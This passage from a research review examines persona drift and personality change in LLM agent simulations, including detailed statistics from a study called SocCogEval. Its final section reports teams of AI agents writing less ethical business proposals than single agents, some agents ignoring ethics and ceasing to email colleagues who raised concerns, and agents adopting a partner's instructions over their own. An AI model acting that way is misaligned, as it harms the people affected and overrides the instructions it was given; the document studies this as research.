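In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, a later study by some of the same researchers, agents played students with high or moderate ADHD who told a friend about their school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models rated 18 symptoms, for a maximum total score of 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four. The growing length of the text can't explain this fall, because the raters saw only the latest four turns each time.

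In the other conditions, the software inserted a message that only the agent could see and removed it after the agent's next reply. The messages appeared either on a fixed schedule or when the ratings had moved far enough from their starting point. From the eighth turn on, repeating the whole persona slowed the decline by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder by 22–27%. Timing the messages by the ratings worked no better overall than the fixed schedule.

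The short reminder told the agent to remember the persona in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the text) without saying what the persona was. This helped, so the model could still use the description late in the conversation. But the effect wore off quickly. When the full persona was sent on the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points across intervals that contained a message and fell by 5.2 across those that did not, although the 5.2-point drop includes the steep early decline.

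A third type of message, in which a separate model corrected the symptoms whose ratings had changed, worked much better and slowed the decline by 87%. The average score still fell from 26.6 to 18.9, partly because no message could take effect until after the eighth turn. The same four raters supplied both the ratings used for these corrections and the final scores. The agent therefore received advice on which of the scored symptoms to show, so the 87% may overstate how much better it portrayed the student in other respects.

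Personas don't always fade. In *ANIMASK* (2026), models played characters in simulated stories. Their agreement with the assigned knowledge, relationships and traits averaged 87 to 96 out of 100, and typically didn't decline over a whole story. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas faded in long dialogues, but less when the dialogue kept addressing the persona than when it was about a task. In a story, the model has to keep deciding what its particular character would do, whereas a chat about a school day soon moves away from the character's symptoms.

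### Stable but inaccurate patients

An agent can portray a persona consistently but inaccurately. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used personas based on five published case reports. The prompts left out the real patients' scores on the EDE-Q, an eating disorder questionnaire scored from 0 to 6.

The simulated patients' answers were highly repeatable. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same answer. But every model overstated how ill the patients were, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. The mildest real patient scored 2.64, while the six models gave her persona scores between 4.08 and 5.37. The models distinguished the patients somewhat by behaviour, such as restricting food, but gave nearly all of them the maximum score for distress about body shape and weight.

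The choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance in scores and the choice of patient for only 14%, almost the reverse of the ADHD study. All five patients had an eating disorder, so their personas differed far less than the ADHD ones. The smaller share for patients therefore need not mean that the models followed these personas less closely.

Five of the models also took part in conversations of nine questions and answers. Self-reported severity rose slightly in four of the models, by 0.08 to 0.22 points, moving further from the real scores. The three topics came in random order, so a fixed sequence can't explain the average rise. Observers' ratings followed no common pattern, rising for patients played by Gemini and DeepSeek and falling for those played by GPT-5.4. Models therefore don't always drift towards an average, milder character.

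### Debates between different models

In the studies of simulated students and patients, every agent had the same kind of neutral partner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) varied the partner and kept the number of turns the same. Two agents debated a controversial topic for 20 turns, one instructed to support a statement and the other to oppose it. Models debated copies of themselves as well as other models.

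The agents rated their own stance after each turn. In conversations with other models, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move towards the middle whether they were assigned to support or oppose a statement, and GPT agents assigned to oppose one could end up more supportive of it. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout. Some habits also spread between models. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners started doing so more than they had with copies of themselves.

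To measure this influence more generally, Ko and Geiping converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style, which makes it a point in a space with 384 dimensions. Let a and b be the final replies of models A and B after debates with their own copies, and m the final reply of A after a debate with B. The pull of B on A is then:

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

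The pull is 0 if A has not moved toward B and 1 if it has moved the whole distance. It averaged 0.27 for Claude Haiku and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, which the researchers interpret as resistance in Haiku and malleability in nano.

Some of this pull could arise without any influence. The reply a contains chance features of one debate. Both b and a new debate lack them, so losing them counts as movement towards B. If two models had the same typical final reply and varied equally from debate to debate, the expected pull would be about 0.5 even if they ignored each other. Repeating the debates between copies would show how large this effect is. The spread of Claude Haiku's habit is better evidence of influence because it doesn't depend on this formula.

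The evidence for "attractors", regions where each model's debates with itself tend to end, has a similar weakness. Ko and Geiping take the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divide it by the spread of the first model's own replies. They treat values above 1 as separation. But the distance always includes that spread, so the score can't be below 1, and two identical sets of replies would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. The score therefore adds little evidence for characteristic end points, though the plots and the models' different habits do suggest them.

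### Why a persona might fade

One explanation is that the persona instructions receive less weight as the text grows. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next word. These weights add up to 1, so if a model spread them evenly, a 200-word persona would receive 50% of the attention in a 400-word text and 5% in a 4,000-word text.

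Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model talk to each other under different instructions, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. Llama 2 70B followed its own instructions noticeably less within eight rounds. They also measured attention in the smaller 7B version. In the part of the network they show, the share of attention on the instructions stayed almost level during each reply but dropped from one turn to the next. If attention were spread evenly over all the words, that share would decline gradually with every new word.

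They call the link between attention and drift a hypothesis, because they observed only that the two occurred together. If it is correct, the partner's words may weaken the effect of the instructions more than the agent's own words do, and a long monologue would cause less drift than a conversation of the same length.

Another explanation is accommodation, in which an agent takes on its partner's manner or role. The agents in Li and colleagues' experiment also gradually began to follow the partner's instructions. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) examined over 2,500 conversations, most of them between a customer and a seller, and found a more extreme form. An agent booking a hotel room, for example, would start talking as if it were the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting, and typically after seven or more turns. About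 93% of conversations still ended in a completed deal, so success rates did not reveal the problem.

Customers slipped into the seller's role more often than sellers slipped into the customer's, so accommodation is not the only possible explanation. A seller who answers questions and makes helpful offers behaves much like the assistant these models are trained to be. A customer who stopped acting and returned to that default would appear to copy the seller.

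This return to the default assistant is the remaining explanation. *Persistent Personas?* found that agents became more like the same model without a persona as dialogues went on. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a case in which the change was sudden. "Paul", a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to refer to Paul as someone else after a series of automatic status checks. The repeated checks were an obvious possible cause, but the software had also stopped sending the persona instructions after the first turn, while the conversation history remained.

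In the experiments that followed, agents that received the instructions on every turn showed no failures in 20 sessions, even after 15 status checks. Without the instructions, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single check was enough to cause a failure. A rich conversation with a person could sustain the persona for at least one more turn, and restoring the instructions brought it back. Some agents resumed normal conversation without becoming Paul again. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the instructions. A software fault of this kind could easily be mistaken for personality drift, so it is worth checking what text the model receives at each turn.

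### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character inside three open models. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations of the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default average and the average of all the roles:

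axis = mean activation as the assistant − mean activation across roles

A reply's position along this line indicates how close the model is to its default character. The position also has a causal effect on behaviour. When Lu and colleagues shifted the activations away from the assistant end, models that would normally have called themselves an AI gave themselves human names and life stories. Because the default character can be strengthened or weakened in this way, a model can literally return to it.

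The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. A long conversation therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to its default character.

The content of the latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change since its previous reply. This suggests that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, rather than drifting steadily over the conversation. If so, a persona might fade because the partner's questions change, and a different question could restore it at once.

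None of the models in these conversations had an assigned persona. Nobody has yet shown that the fading ADHD characters move towards the assistant end of the axis, but researchers could measure this in open models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which both studies used.

### How much change is normal

These studies mostly treat change as failure, but people change too. A conscientious employee is distracted some afternoons, and psychologists often think of a trait as the average around which such states vary. An agent that is equally engaged after praise and after an overwhelming workload is consistent, but it doesn't imitate a person well.

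Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, tested for realistic variation. They created 300 simulated employees with Big Five scores drawn from human norms, and one model wrote a story about each employee's day for six workdays. Another 36 models read the same stories and rated four states for each day: engagement at work, creativity, trust in the team and psychological safety (the sense that it is safe to speak up). The analysis covers the 34 models that completed the task.

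Most models reproduced broad patterns well. They linked traits to average states in the right direction in 84.3% of cases, for example by making more conscientious employees more engaged. In 26 of the 34 models, the balance between stable differences among employees and each employee's daily variation was also close to that in human data.

However, the daily variation had little to do with the day's events. The researchers subtracted each simulated employee's own average from the daily scores and correlated what was left with conditions that day. The correlations were around 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people.

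The correlations may have been low in every model, large or small, because of the stories rather than the models that rated the days. All the models read stories by the same author, and if those stories barely conveyed the day's conditions, no reader could recover them. The employees also didn't talk to each other, so the benchmark can't show how their states change when they interact.

How much an agent's scores should change also depends on the instrument. The ADHD index asks about lasting symptoms, so a person's answers should barely change within an hour, and the agents' stable self-reports are realistic in that respect. Ratings of conversation should vary more, because a person with ADHD would not show the same number of symptoms throughout. Researchers would need ratings of real people in the same 18-turn conversation to know how much of the observed fading is abnormal, and Gonnermann-Müller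 and colleagues did not collect them.

### The partner or the longer text

By turn 18 of such a conversation, the partner has said more, but the agent has also generated more text, the persona instructions are further back, and the subject has probably changed. Because these changes happen together, comparing early and late turns can't show which one caused the drift.

Using a neutral partner doesn't show whether an agent is accommodating to its partner or dropping its assigned role. Such a partner has no strong character to copy, but its calm, attentive questions sound much like a default assistant, so either process would make the agent sound more like one. Li and colleagues came closer to a test by removing the partner's special instructions, and their agents still drifted. But the partner was still talking, so its words could have influenced the agents even though it had no assigned character.

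Ko and Geiping can show that different partners have different effects, because all their main debates had the same number of turns. But a model debating its own copy still has a partner, so they can't show what writing 20 turns without a partner would do. Testing that requires matched agents that write as often as the others but in private. Among these studies, only Frisch and Giulianelli's includes such a comparison, and their solitary writers wrote just one story each.

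## Experiments that compare interacting agents with isolated copies

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) describes a simulation in which ten agents that started out identical, with no predefined personalities, moved around a space and exchanged messages. It reports that different personalities emerged as the agents formed communities. However, the agents might also have changed if each had been run in isolation.

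In SocCogEval, Zheng and colleagues compared interacting agents with isolated copies. This is the most direct test so far of whether conversation changes an agent's answers about itself.

### Eight copies and six conditions

In the main experiment, every agent runs on Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. The only planned difference between the agents at the start is their private brief, a short document about the budget they have to divide. In the "Greenfield" scenario, a committee distributes $10 million among five areas such as education and green spaces. Brief A contains community data that favours education, and brief B contains data on wellbeing, green space and mental health. In "Riverton", a committee spends $5 million on its company's transition to AI. There, brief A favours efficiency and technology, and brief B favours the workforce.

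Each run has eight agents, and the six conditions differ in what those agents receive and do:

| Condition | Private briefs | During the 30 rounds | Runs per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | A for four agents, B for the other four | agents talk in pairs, only with others who have the same brief | 8 |
| No-interaction control | A for four, B for four | nothing | 5 |
| Solo-generation control | A for four, B for four | each agent writes privately | 5 |
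| Social without briefs | none | agents talk in pairs within two groups of four | 5 |
| Untreated | none | nothing | 3 |
| Open network | A for all eight | any agent can talk with any other | 7 |

Zheng and colleagues mainly compare the social condition with the no-interaction control, because both use the same briefs. The open network differs from the social condition in its briefs as well as in who can talk to whom, so they draw no conclusions from it about the network's effect.

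### A drift score for each agent

At the start and the end, each agent fills in the ten-item Big Five Inventory, which has nothing to do with budgets. Agents in the no-interaction control fill it in twice with nothing in between. An agent's drift is the sum of the changes in its five trait scores, ignoring their direction:

drift = |change in E| + |change in A| + |change in C| + |change in N| + |change in O|

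The letters stand for the five traits, from extraversion to openness. Each trait score is the average of two ratings from 1 to 5, so it changes in half-point steps. An agent's total drift can range from 0 to 20, and the score for a run is the average drift of its eight agents.

One agent in a Riverton run gave these answers:

| | E | A | C | N | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
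| After | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Size of change | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's drift was 1.5, the amount that three one-point changes among the ten ratings would produce. It also changed its proposed budget, moving five percentage points from training to automation and five from data infrastructure to employee support, which it had begun to call a "Human Readiness Shield". A matching agent with the same brief but no conversations gave the same personality answers and budget both times, so its drift was 0.

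This pair makes the difference look larger than it usually was. Zheng and colleagues used a fixed rule to pick a typical agent from the social condition, but its counterpart drifted unusually little. The average agent in Riverton's no-interaction control drifted by 0.71.

### Drift with and without conversation

The average drift in each condition was:

| Condition | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
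| Social | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Solo-generation control | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| No-interaction control | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Social without briefs | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Untreated | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Agents that talked drifted 0.917 further than those in the no-interaction control in Greenfield and 0.912 further in Riverton. That is about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale, or nearly two more one-point changes among an agent's ten ratings.

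Zheng and colleagues tested these differences with an exact permutation test. For each scenario, the test takes the 13 run averages (eight social, five control) and goes through all 1,287 ways of choosing which five count as controls. In Greenfield, all eight social runs had more drift than any control run, so no other labelling gives as large a difference, and p is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, one social run equalled the highest control run. Five labellings give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p is 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

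The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Agents in the social condition drifted only 0.49 and 0.65 more than untreated copies, which had no brief. Copies with a brief drifted less than untreated copies in both scenarios, so a brief may make an agent's answers steadier, but neither difference is statistically significant and there were only three untreated runs. Conversation without briefs produced the most drift in Greenfield, but its effect in Riverton was small and not significant.

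### Private writing

The solo-generation control separates the effect of talking with partners from the effect of writing about the budget. In each round, every agent writes three private texts: its reasoning about the budget, a reconsideration of that reasoning from another angle, and its current best answer. The prompts include an instruction not to address or imagine another person. Eight agents produce 720 texts over 30 rounds, which equals the number of turns in a social run, and the software updates their memories as often as in a social run.

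Agents that wrote privately drifted further than the no-interaction control by 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.0159) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.0079), which is 75% and 78% of the total effect. The remaining 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p = 0.392), which conversation could account for, are not statistically significant. The 95% intervals for these remainders run from slightly below zero to about 0.5, so the data are compatible with no social effect on these answers and also with one that makes up about half of the total.

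The remaining difference is positive in both scenarios, so a larger study might well confirm it. Given how much the runs varied, researchers would need nearly 20 runs per condition in Greenfield and more than 50 in Riverton for an 80% chance of detecting differences of this size.

The talking and writing conditions are also imperfectly matched. Zheng and colleagues matched the number of texts but not their length, because they had not saved the token counts of the earlier social runs. In the private prompts, they also instructed the agent to resolve a tension or uncertainty in its own reasoning, which may have encouraged it to change. A more neutral writing task might produce less drift, which would mean that conversation accounts for more of the effect.

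There is better evidence that partners influenced how the agents wrote about the budget. Every five rounds, the researchers asked the agents for their current views and measured how many words the answers shared. Over time, word overlap within groups increased relative to overlap between groups. The solo writers showed no such increase. Agents that talked also predicted the budgets of group members better than those of outsiders, with average errors of 4.2 and 7.1 percentage points in Greenfield. This may show only that they had more information about their own group, since they never talked with the outsiders.

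### Opinions with and without peers

The social effect is much easier to detect in agents' opinions on the subject under discussion. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) used three small open models to run ten-round discussions of abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections among 25 agents with assigned roles and opinions. In each group run, the agents read what others had written in the previous round. In a matched solo run, the same agents started from the same first-round texts but then saw only their own. A separate model rated the opinion in each text on a scale from −1 to 1.

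The variance of opinions fell from 0.573 to 0.324 in the solo runs and to 0.113 in the groups, so a little over half of the groups' loss of diversity also occurred without any contact. But groups ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons, a far more consistent difference than the one between talking and writing in SocCogEval. Solo agents became more moderate on average, while groups became more extreme. In 53 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side.

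Some of the solo change probably comes from the prompts. Nearly all of that change happened between the first and second rounds, and only the first-round prompt instructed agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. The 108 comparisons also share 36 solo runs, so they are not independent.

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, found that agents' opinions can converge or diverge without peers, depending on the model. Ten agents answered six balanced questions about electric-car subsidies in each of 20 rounds, with or without discussion. Without discussion, the standard deviation of their opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 in GPT-4.1 and fell from 0.47 to 0.14 in Claude Opus 5. With discussion, it fell to 0.34 in GPT-4.1 and 0.16 in Claude Opus 5. A researcher who had only the discussion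 runs would conclude that discussion made the Claude agents converge, although they converged just as much without it.

With more strongly committed personas, the same model gave the opposite result. All Claude Opus 5 agents stayed on their assigned side without a discussion, but only 60% did with one. This is good evidence that the discussion mattered, but it doesn't show that the other agents' arguments did. The isolated agents wrote no statements, so the comparison combines the effect of reading other agents' statements with the effect of writing one's own, as the main comparison in SocCogEval does.

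### Other models

The drift also varies greatly between models. Zheng and colleagues repeated the main comparison on five further models with eight social and five control runs per scenario:

| Model | Control drift, Greenfield / Riverton | Added by conversation, Greenfield | Added by conversation, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.55 / 1.69 | 1.645 (p = 0.0008) | 1.289 (p = 0.0008) |
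| Seed-2.0-mini | 1.59 / 1.00 | 0.631 (p = 0.0008) | 0.836 (p = 0.0008) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.23 / 0.50 | 0.533 (p = 0.11) | 1.125 (p = 0.0008) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.112 (p = 0.11) | 0.003 (p = 1.00) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.15 / 4.15 | 0.108 (p = 0.81) | 0.295 (p = 0.48) |

GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7-Flash show almost no effect of conversation. GPT-4.1-mini's answers are stable with or without prior conversation, while GLM-4.7-Flash's answers vary so much that an effect would be hard to detect.

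A respondent that picks every rating at random provides a useful benchmark for drift. Its score for one trait would differ between two sittings by 1.13 points on average, for a total of 5.67 across all five traits. When each model answered the identical prompt twice, GLM-4.7-Flash drifted by 4.85 and GPT-4.1-mini by 0.55. Without this benchmark or a control, a drift of 4 could look like a dramatic change of personality.

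Conversation had the largest effect on Qwen3-VL-32B, adding 3.1 points to its drift. That is more than half the drift that random answers would produce. Its agents may have changed their self-descriptions a great deal, or the long conversation history may have made their answers erratic.

Zheng and colleagues initially tested five models, including Qwen3-VL-32B, with only three runs per condition. All five effects were positive when averaged over the two scenarios (sign test, p = 0.031). But a sign test ignores size, so it counts GPT-4.1-mini's effect of 0.09 as much as Qwen3-VL-32B's 3.1. Three runs are also very few, and Llama 4 Scout's effect in Greenfield rose from 0.10 to 0.53 after the researchers added more.

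### Agents, runs and independence

Treating the 64 drift scores from eight social runs as independent observations would be pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates this with a test of whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives p = 0.00000027, whereas averaging each rat's measurements and comparing the two averages with 50 gives p = 0.287. Repeated measurements describe each rat more precisely, but the sample size is still two.

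Influence between subjects creates a similar problem. Animals that share a cage affect each other's behaviour and gut bacteria, so *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* recommends counting cages rather than animals. In a simulation, the equivalent unit is the run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) similarly recommends reducing each independent run to one number and analysing those numbers.

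The intraclass correlation can show how much difference this makes. Here, it measures how alike agents in the same run are, compared with agents in other runs of the same condition. With n agents per run, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Dividing the total number of agents by the design effect gives the effective number of independent agents. If the ICC is zero, every agent counts as independent. If it is 1, the design effect equals the number of agents per run, so each run counts as one agent. When runs are large, even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number. With an ICC of 0.05, a thousand agents in one run carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

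Zheng and colleagues calculated these figures for their drift scores, setting the design effect to 1 where the correlation was negative:

| Condition | Agents | ICC | Design effect | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, social | 64 | −0.079 | 1.00 | 64 |
| Greenfield, no interaction | 40 | 0.129 | 1.91 | 21 |
| Riverton, social | 64 | 0.034 | 1.24 | 52 |
| Riverton, no interaction | 40 | 0.043 | 1.30 | 31 |

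The largest correlation, which reduces the effective sample size from 40 agents to 21, comes from agents that never met, so interaction can't have caused it. It may be due to chance, since there were only five runs, or to something else the agents in a run shared, such as the state of the server. The correlations among agents that did talk are close to zero.

This weakens the paper's central claim that social interaction breaks the independence of copies. Its evidence is the higher average drift, but an average can move without any dependence between agents. If eight copies each read the same persuasive essay in private, all eight might answer differently afterwards, although none had influenced another. Showing dependence would require agents in the same run to resemble each other more than agents in different runs do, and the measured correlations give no sign of that.

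However, the correlations could easily miss a real dependence. They use the size of each agent's drift and ignore its direction, so two agents that both became more extraverted look the same as two that moved in opposite directions. The agents talked only within groups of four. If drift were correlated within groups but not between them, an agent's drift would correlate with that of only three of the seven other agents in its run, and the average correlation for the run would be less than half the correlation within a group. Eight runs are too few to estimate such small values well.

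The run is still the right unit for comparing conditions, because agents that exchange messages can influence each other even if a small sample shows no correlation between them. The choice of unit often has little effect on the conclusion. *The impact of co-housing on murine aging studies* reanalysed several mouse studies and found that allowing for shared cages usually made no practical difference. In SocCogEval, the main result is significant with either unit. But the comparison between the social condition and untreated copies in Riverton has p = 0.002 when agents are the unit and p = 0.0545 when runs are, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

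Treating each run as one observation makes small experiments much less informative. With three runs in each of two conditions, a permutation test has only 20 ways to assign the labels. Even if every social run exceeds every control run, swapping all the labels gives an equally large difference, so the smallest possible two-sided p is 2/20, or 0.10, and no result can be significant at the 0.05 level. With four runs per condition, the minimum is 2/70, or 0.029. Zheng and colleagues obtained the three-run minimum when they replaced the agents' structured memory with verbatim excerpts from their conversations. Drift exceeded the untreated level by 1.708 and 0.958, more than with the structured memory, so the memory software probably did not create the effect, but three runs are too few to establish this.

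Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) say in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* that most published findings about simulated societies come from a single run. They ran the same world of 50 agents ten times and found that 32 of 37 measures were stable across runs. One of the five unstable measures was whether agents preferred contacts from their own region, so a single run could have suggested a preference that the next run would not show. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used 30 runs of a simulated online forum to avoid relying on a single run.

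### Noise in a ten-item questionnaire

Two items per trait measure personality only roughly, even in people. In *Who feels like they belong?*, a study of college students, alpha for the ten-item inventory ranged from 0.22 for openness to 0.70 for extraversion, and retest correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The alphas are low partly by design, because the two items for each trait cover different aspects of it. The retest correlations are a greater concern for a before-and-after comparison.

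Random error matters more for drift than for most scores because drift ignores the direction of change. Suppose an agent scores 3.0 for extraversion before a simulation and is equally likely to score 2.5 or 3.5 afterwards. Its average score afterwards is still 3.0, but its drift is 0.5 every time. If long conversations only made answers more random, average drift would rise without any change in the agents' typical self-descriptions.

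The keying gives better protection against a tendency to agree with every item. Each trait has one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item, so the proportion of reverse-keyed items, p, is 0.5. Under the equation of Meyer and colleagues, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p) × b, where θ is the trait level and b is the response bias, so the bias cancels when p is 0.5. If an agent came to agree more with every item during the discussion, that change would not add to its drift, except near the ends of the scale. A growing preference for flattering answers would still add to its drift, because balanced keying doesn't cancel that preference.

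### The retest at temperature zero

To remove randomness from sampling the answers, Zheng and colleagues gave the questionnaire again at temperature zero, using the agents' saved states from before and after the 30 rounds. The difference between the social condition and the no-interaction control was even larger, at 1.227 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 1.094 in Riverton (p = 0.0031). The drift in the main experiment is therefore more than random variation between two sittings.

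However, the retest made it easy to find an effect. An agent in the no-interaction control has exactly the same prompt both times, so at temperature zero its drift is zero by design. Any change in the social agents' answers then counts as evidence of an effect, even if the new text in their prompts was barely enough to move a rating from 3 to 4. Solo writers would be a fairer comparison because their prompts also contain new text, but the retest covered only the social condition and the no-interaction control.

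Accumulated text can change behaviour considerably. When Alisch and colleagues gave agents the memories of other agents, the recipients' measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donors', slightly further than when the researchers swapped the agents' persona prompts. The memories are notes that the agents wrote about their own experiences, so this experiment doesn't separate the influence of other agents from that of an agent's own writing either.

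### Which traits changed

Signed changes are harder to explain as noise, since random rises and falls tend to cancel. The next table gives the average change in the social condition minus the average change in the no-interaction control. The numbers in brackets show how many of the eight social runs moved in the direction of that difference:

| Trait | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.302 (8) | −0.084 (5) |
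| Agreeableness | +0.014 (3) | −0.263 (8) |
| Conscientiousness | +0.072 (7) | +0.016 (1) |
| Neuroticism | +0.358 (8) | +0.053 (5) |
| Openness | +0.072 (6) | −0.362 (7) |

Agents became more extraverted and more neurotic after discussing the community grant, and less agreeable and less open after discussing the company's budget. The same four changes appeared at similar sizes in the retest at temperature zero. Zheng and colleagues did not correct for testing ten changes at once, but in three of the ten, all eight runs moved in the same direction, which is unlikely to be chance.

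A general increase in randomness doesn't fit the results in the table well. Noise can move a score in one direction if the score starts near one end of the scale, because it has more room to move towards the other end. The Riverton agent described earlier started at 2.0 for neuroticism and 4.0 for agreeableness. If other agents started at similar levels, more random answers would raise neuroticism and lower agreeableness, much as the table shows. But that agent also started at 5.0 for conscientiousness, which could only fall, and average conscientiousness hardly changed in either scenario.

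No change clearly appeared in both scenarios, so thirty rounds of conversation don't seem to push this model towards any particular personality. What the agents discussed, or how they discussed it, probably determined which answers changed. The published signed changes don't include the agents that wrote alone. If agents that wrote privately about the community grant also became more extraverted and neurotic, the topic would explain those changes better than interaction with other agents would.

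### Effects beyond the questionnaire

SocCogEval includes two other tests of whether the effects of a discussion carry over to other matters. The first measures how often agents switch to a majority's answer. In Riverton, agents that had talked switched 7.2 percentage points less often than the no-interaction control, while in Greenfield there was no difference. The second compares an agent's wording across three versions of one question. This measure also changed only in Riverton, and the question concerns the budget, so it is hardly independent of the discussion.

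Of the three tests, only the personality questionnaire gave a clear result in both scenarios. Zheng and colleagues treat it as the main outcome but acknowledge that they did not publicly register this choice in advance. The solo-generation control is stronger in this respect because they fixed its design before looking at its results.

They list several other limits. The number of agents, the length of the discussion and the grouping did not vary. All agents in a run shared one model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups. For the earlier runs, they did not record every detail of how the software served the model. The questionnaire was developed for people and may have been in the model's training data, so they interpret drift as a change in how the model answers in its role. They gave the questionnaire immediately after the last round, so it is unknown how long the changes last. It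 is also unknown whether an agent that rates itself as less agreeable after 30 rounds becomes harder to bargain with.

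## Behaviour in games, debates and teams

Researchers can study how agents treat one another without a questionnaire by recording what the agents do together, such as how much each pays into a shared fund or whether it copies a teammate's rule-breaking. But group tests are expensive, so developers mostly test models alone and assume that the results also hold in groups. Several studies have checked this assumption by giving one model the same task alone and in a group.

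### Alone and in company

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good in moral dilemmas. The models judged the dilemmas alone, in pairs and in groups of three copies. The groups were told to work towards a shared judgment and discussed each dilemma for six rounds, after which each member reflected privately.

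In dilemmas that involve direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, groups rated the harmful act as more acceptable than individual agents did. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in groups. Across models, this ratio ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where only groups of three differed significantly from individuals, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch.

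The size of the effect is less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The statistical model has terms for the dilemma and the repetition but none for the discussion, so it treats two agents who reached agreement in the same discussion as independent observations. Because the solo agents had no comparable rounds of private writing, the comparison also can't separate the influence of partners from that of prolonged writing, which accounted for most of the personality drift in SocCogEval.

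Human groups show a similar shift, which research attributes to a greater focus on consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models shifted differently, some by becoming more impartial and others by giving less weight to moral rules. Their figures don't settle whether this is right. They report that impartiality rose in groups, but in the results by model, most estimates are negative for impartiality and positive for acceptance of direct harm. Impartiality mostly fell if a positive number means a higher score in groups, and acceptance of harm mostly fell if it means a lower score.

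*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical limits. In ten tasks, the team is a consultancy whose agents have roles such as research director or web-search intern. They exchange emails and write a proposal, for instance to raise a regional bank's profits. In the other two, a software team builds a news recommender or a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Another model grades the proposals from 1 to 7 against Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The software tasks have direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

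With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal receives a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points (1.59 standard deviations) with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals also found those from organisations less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

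A newer model changed the picture. These are the differences in ethics score between organisations and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Claude Sonnet 4's gap was about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had little or no gap because its single agents also scored low. Whether a solo result carries over to a group therefore depends on the model and the task, and researchers can't tell in advance which combinations it will carry over for.

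The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, seldom considered ethics, and they stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. Only the second reason is clearly social, because a single agent given the same narrow jobs one after another might also overlook ethics. The study did not test this. Its single agents did receive the list of roles and instructions to simulate a deliberation, so role-play alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

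### Copying a teammate's cheat

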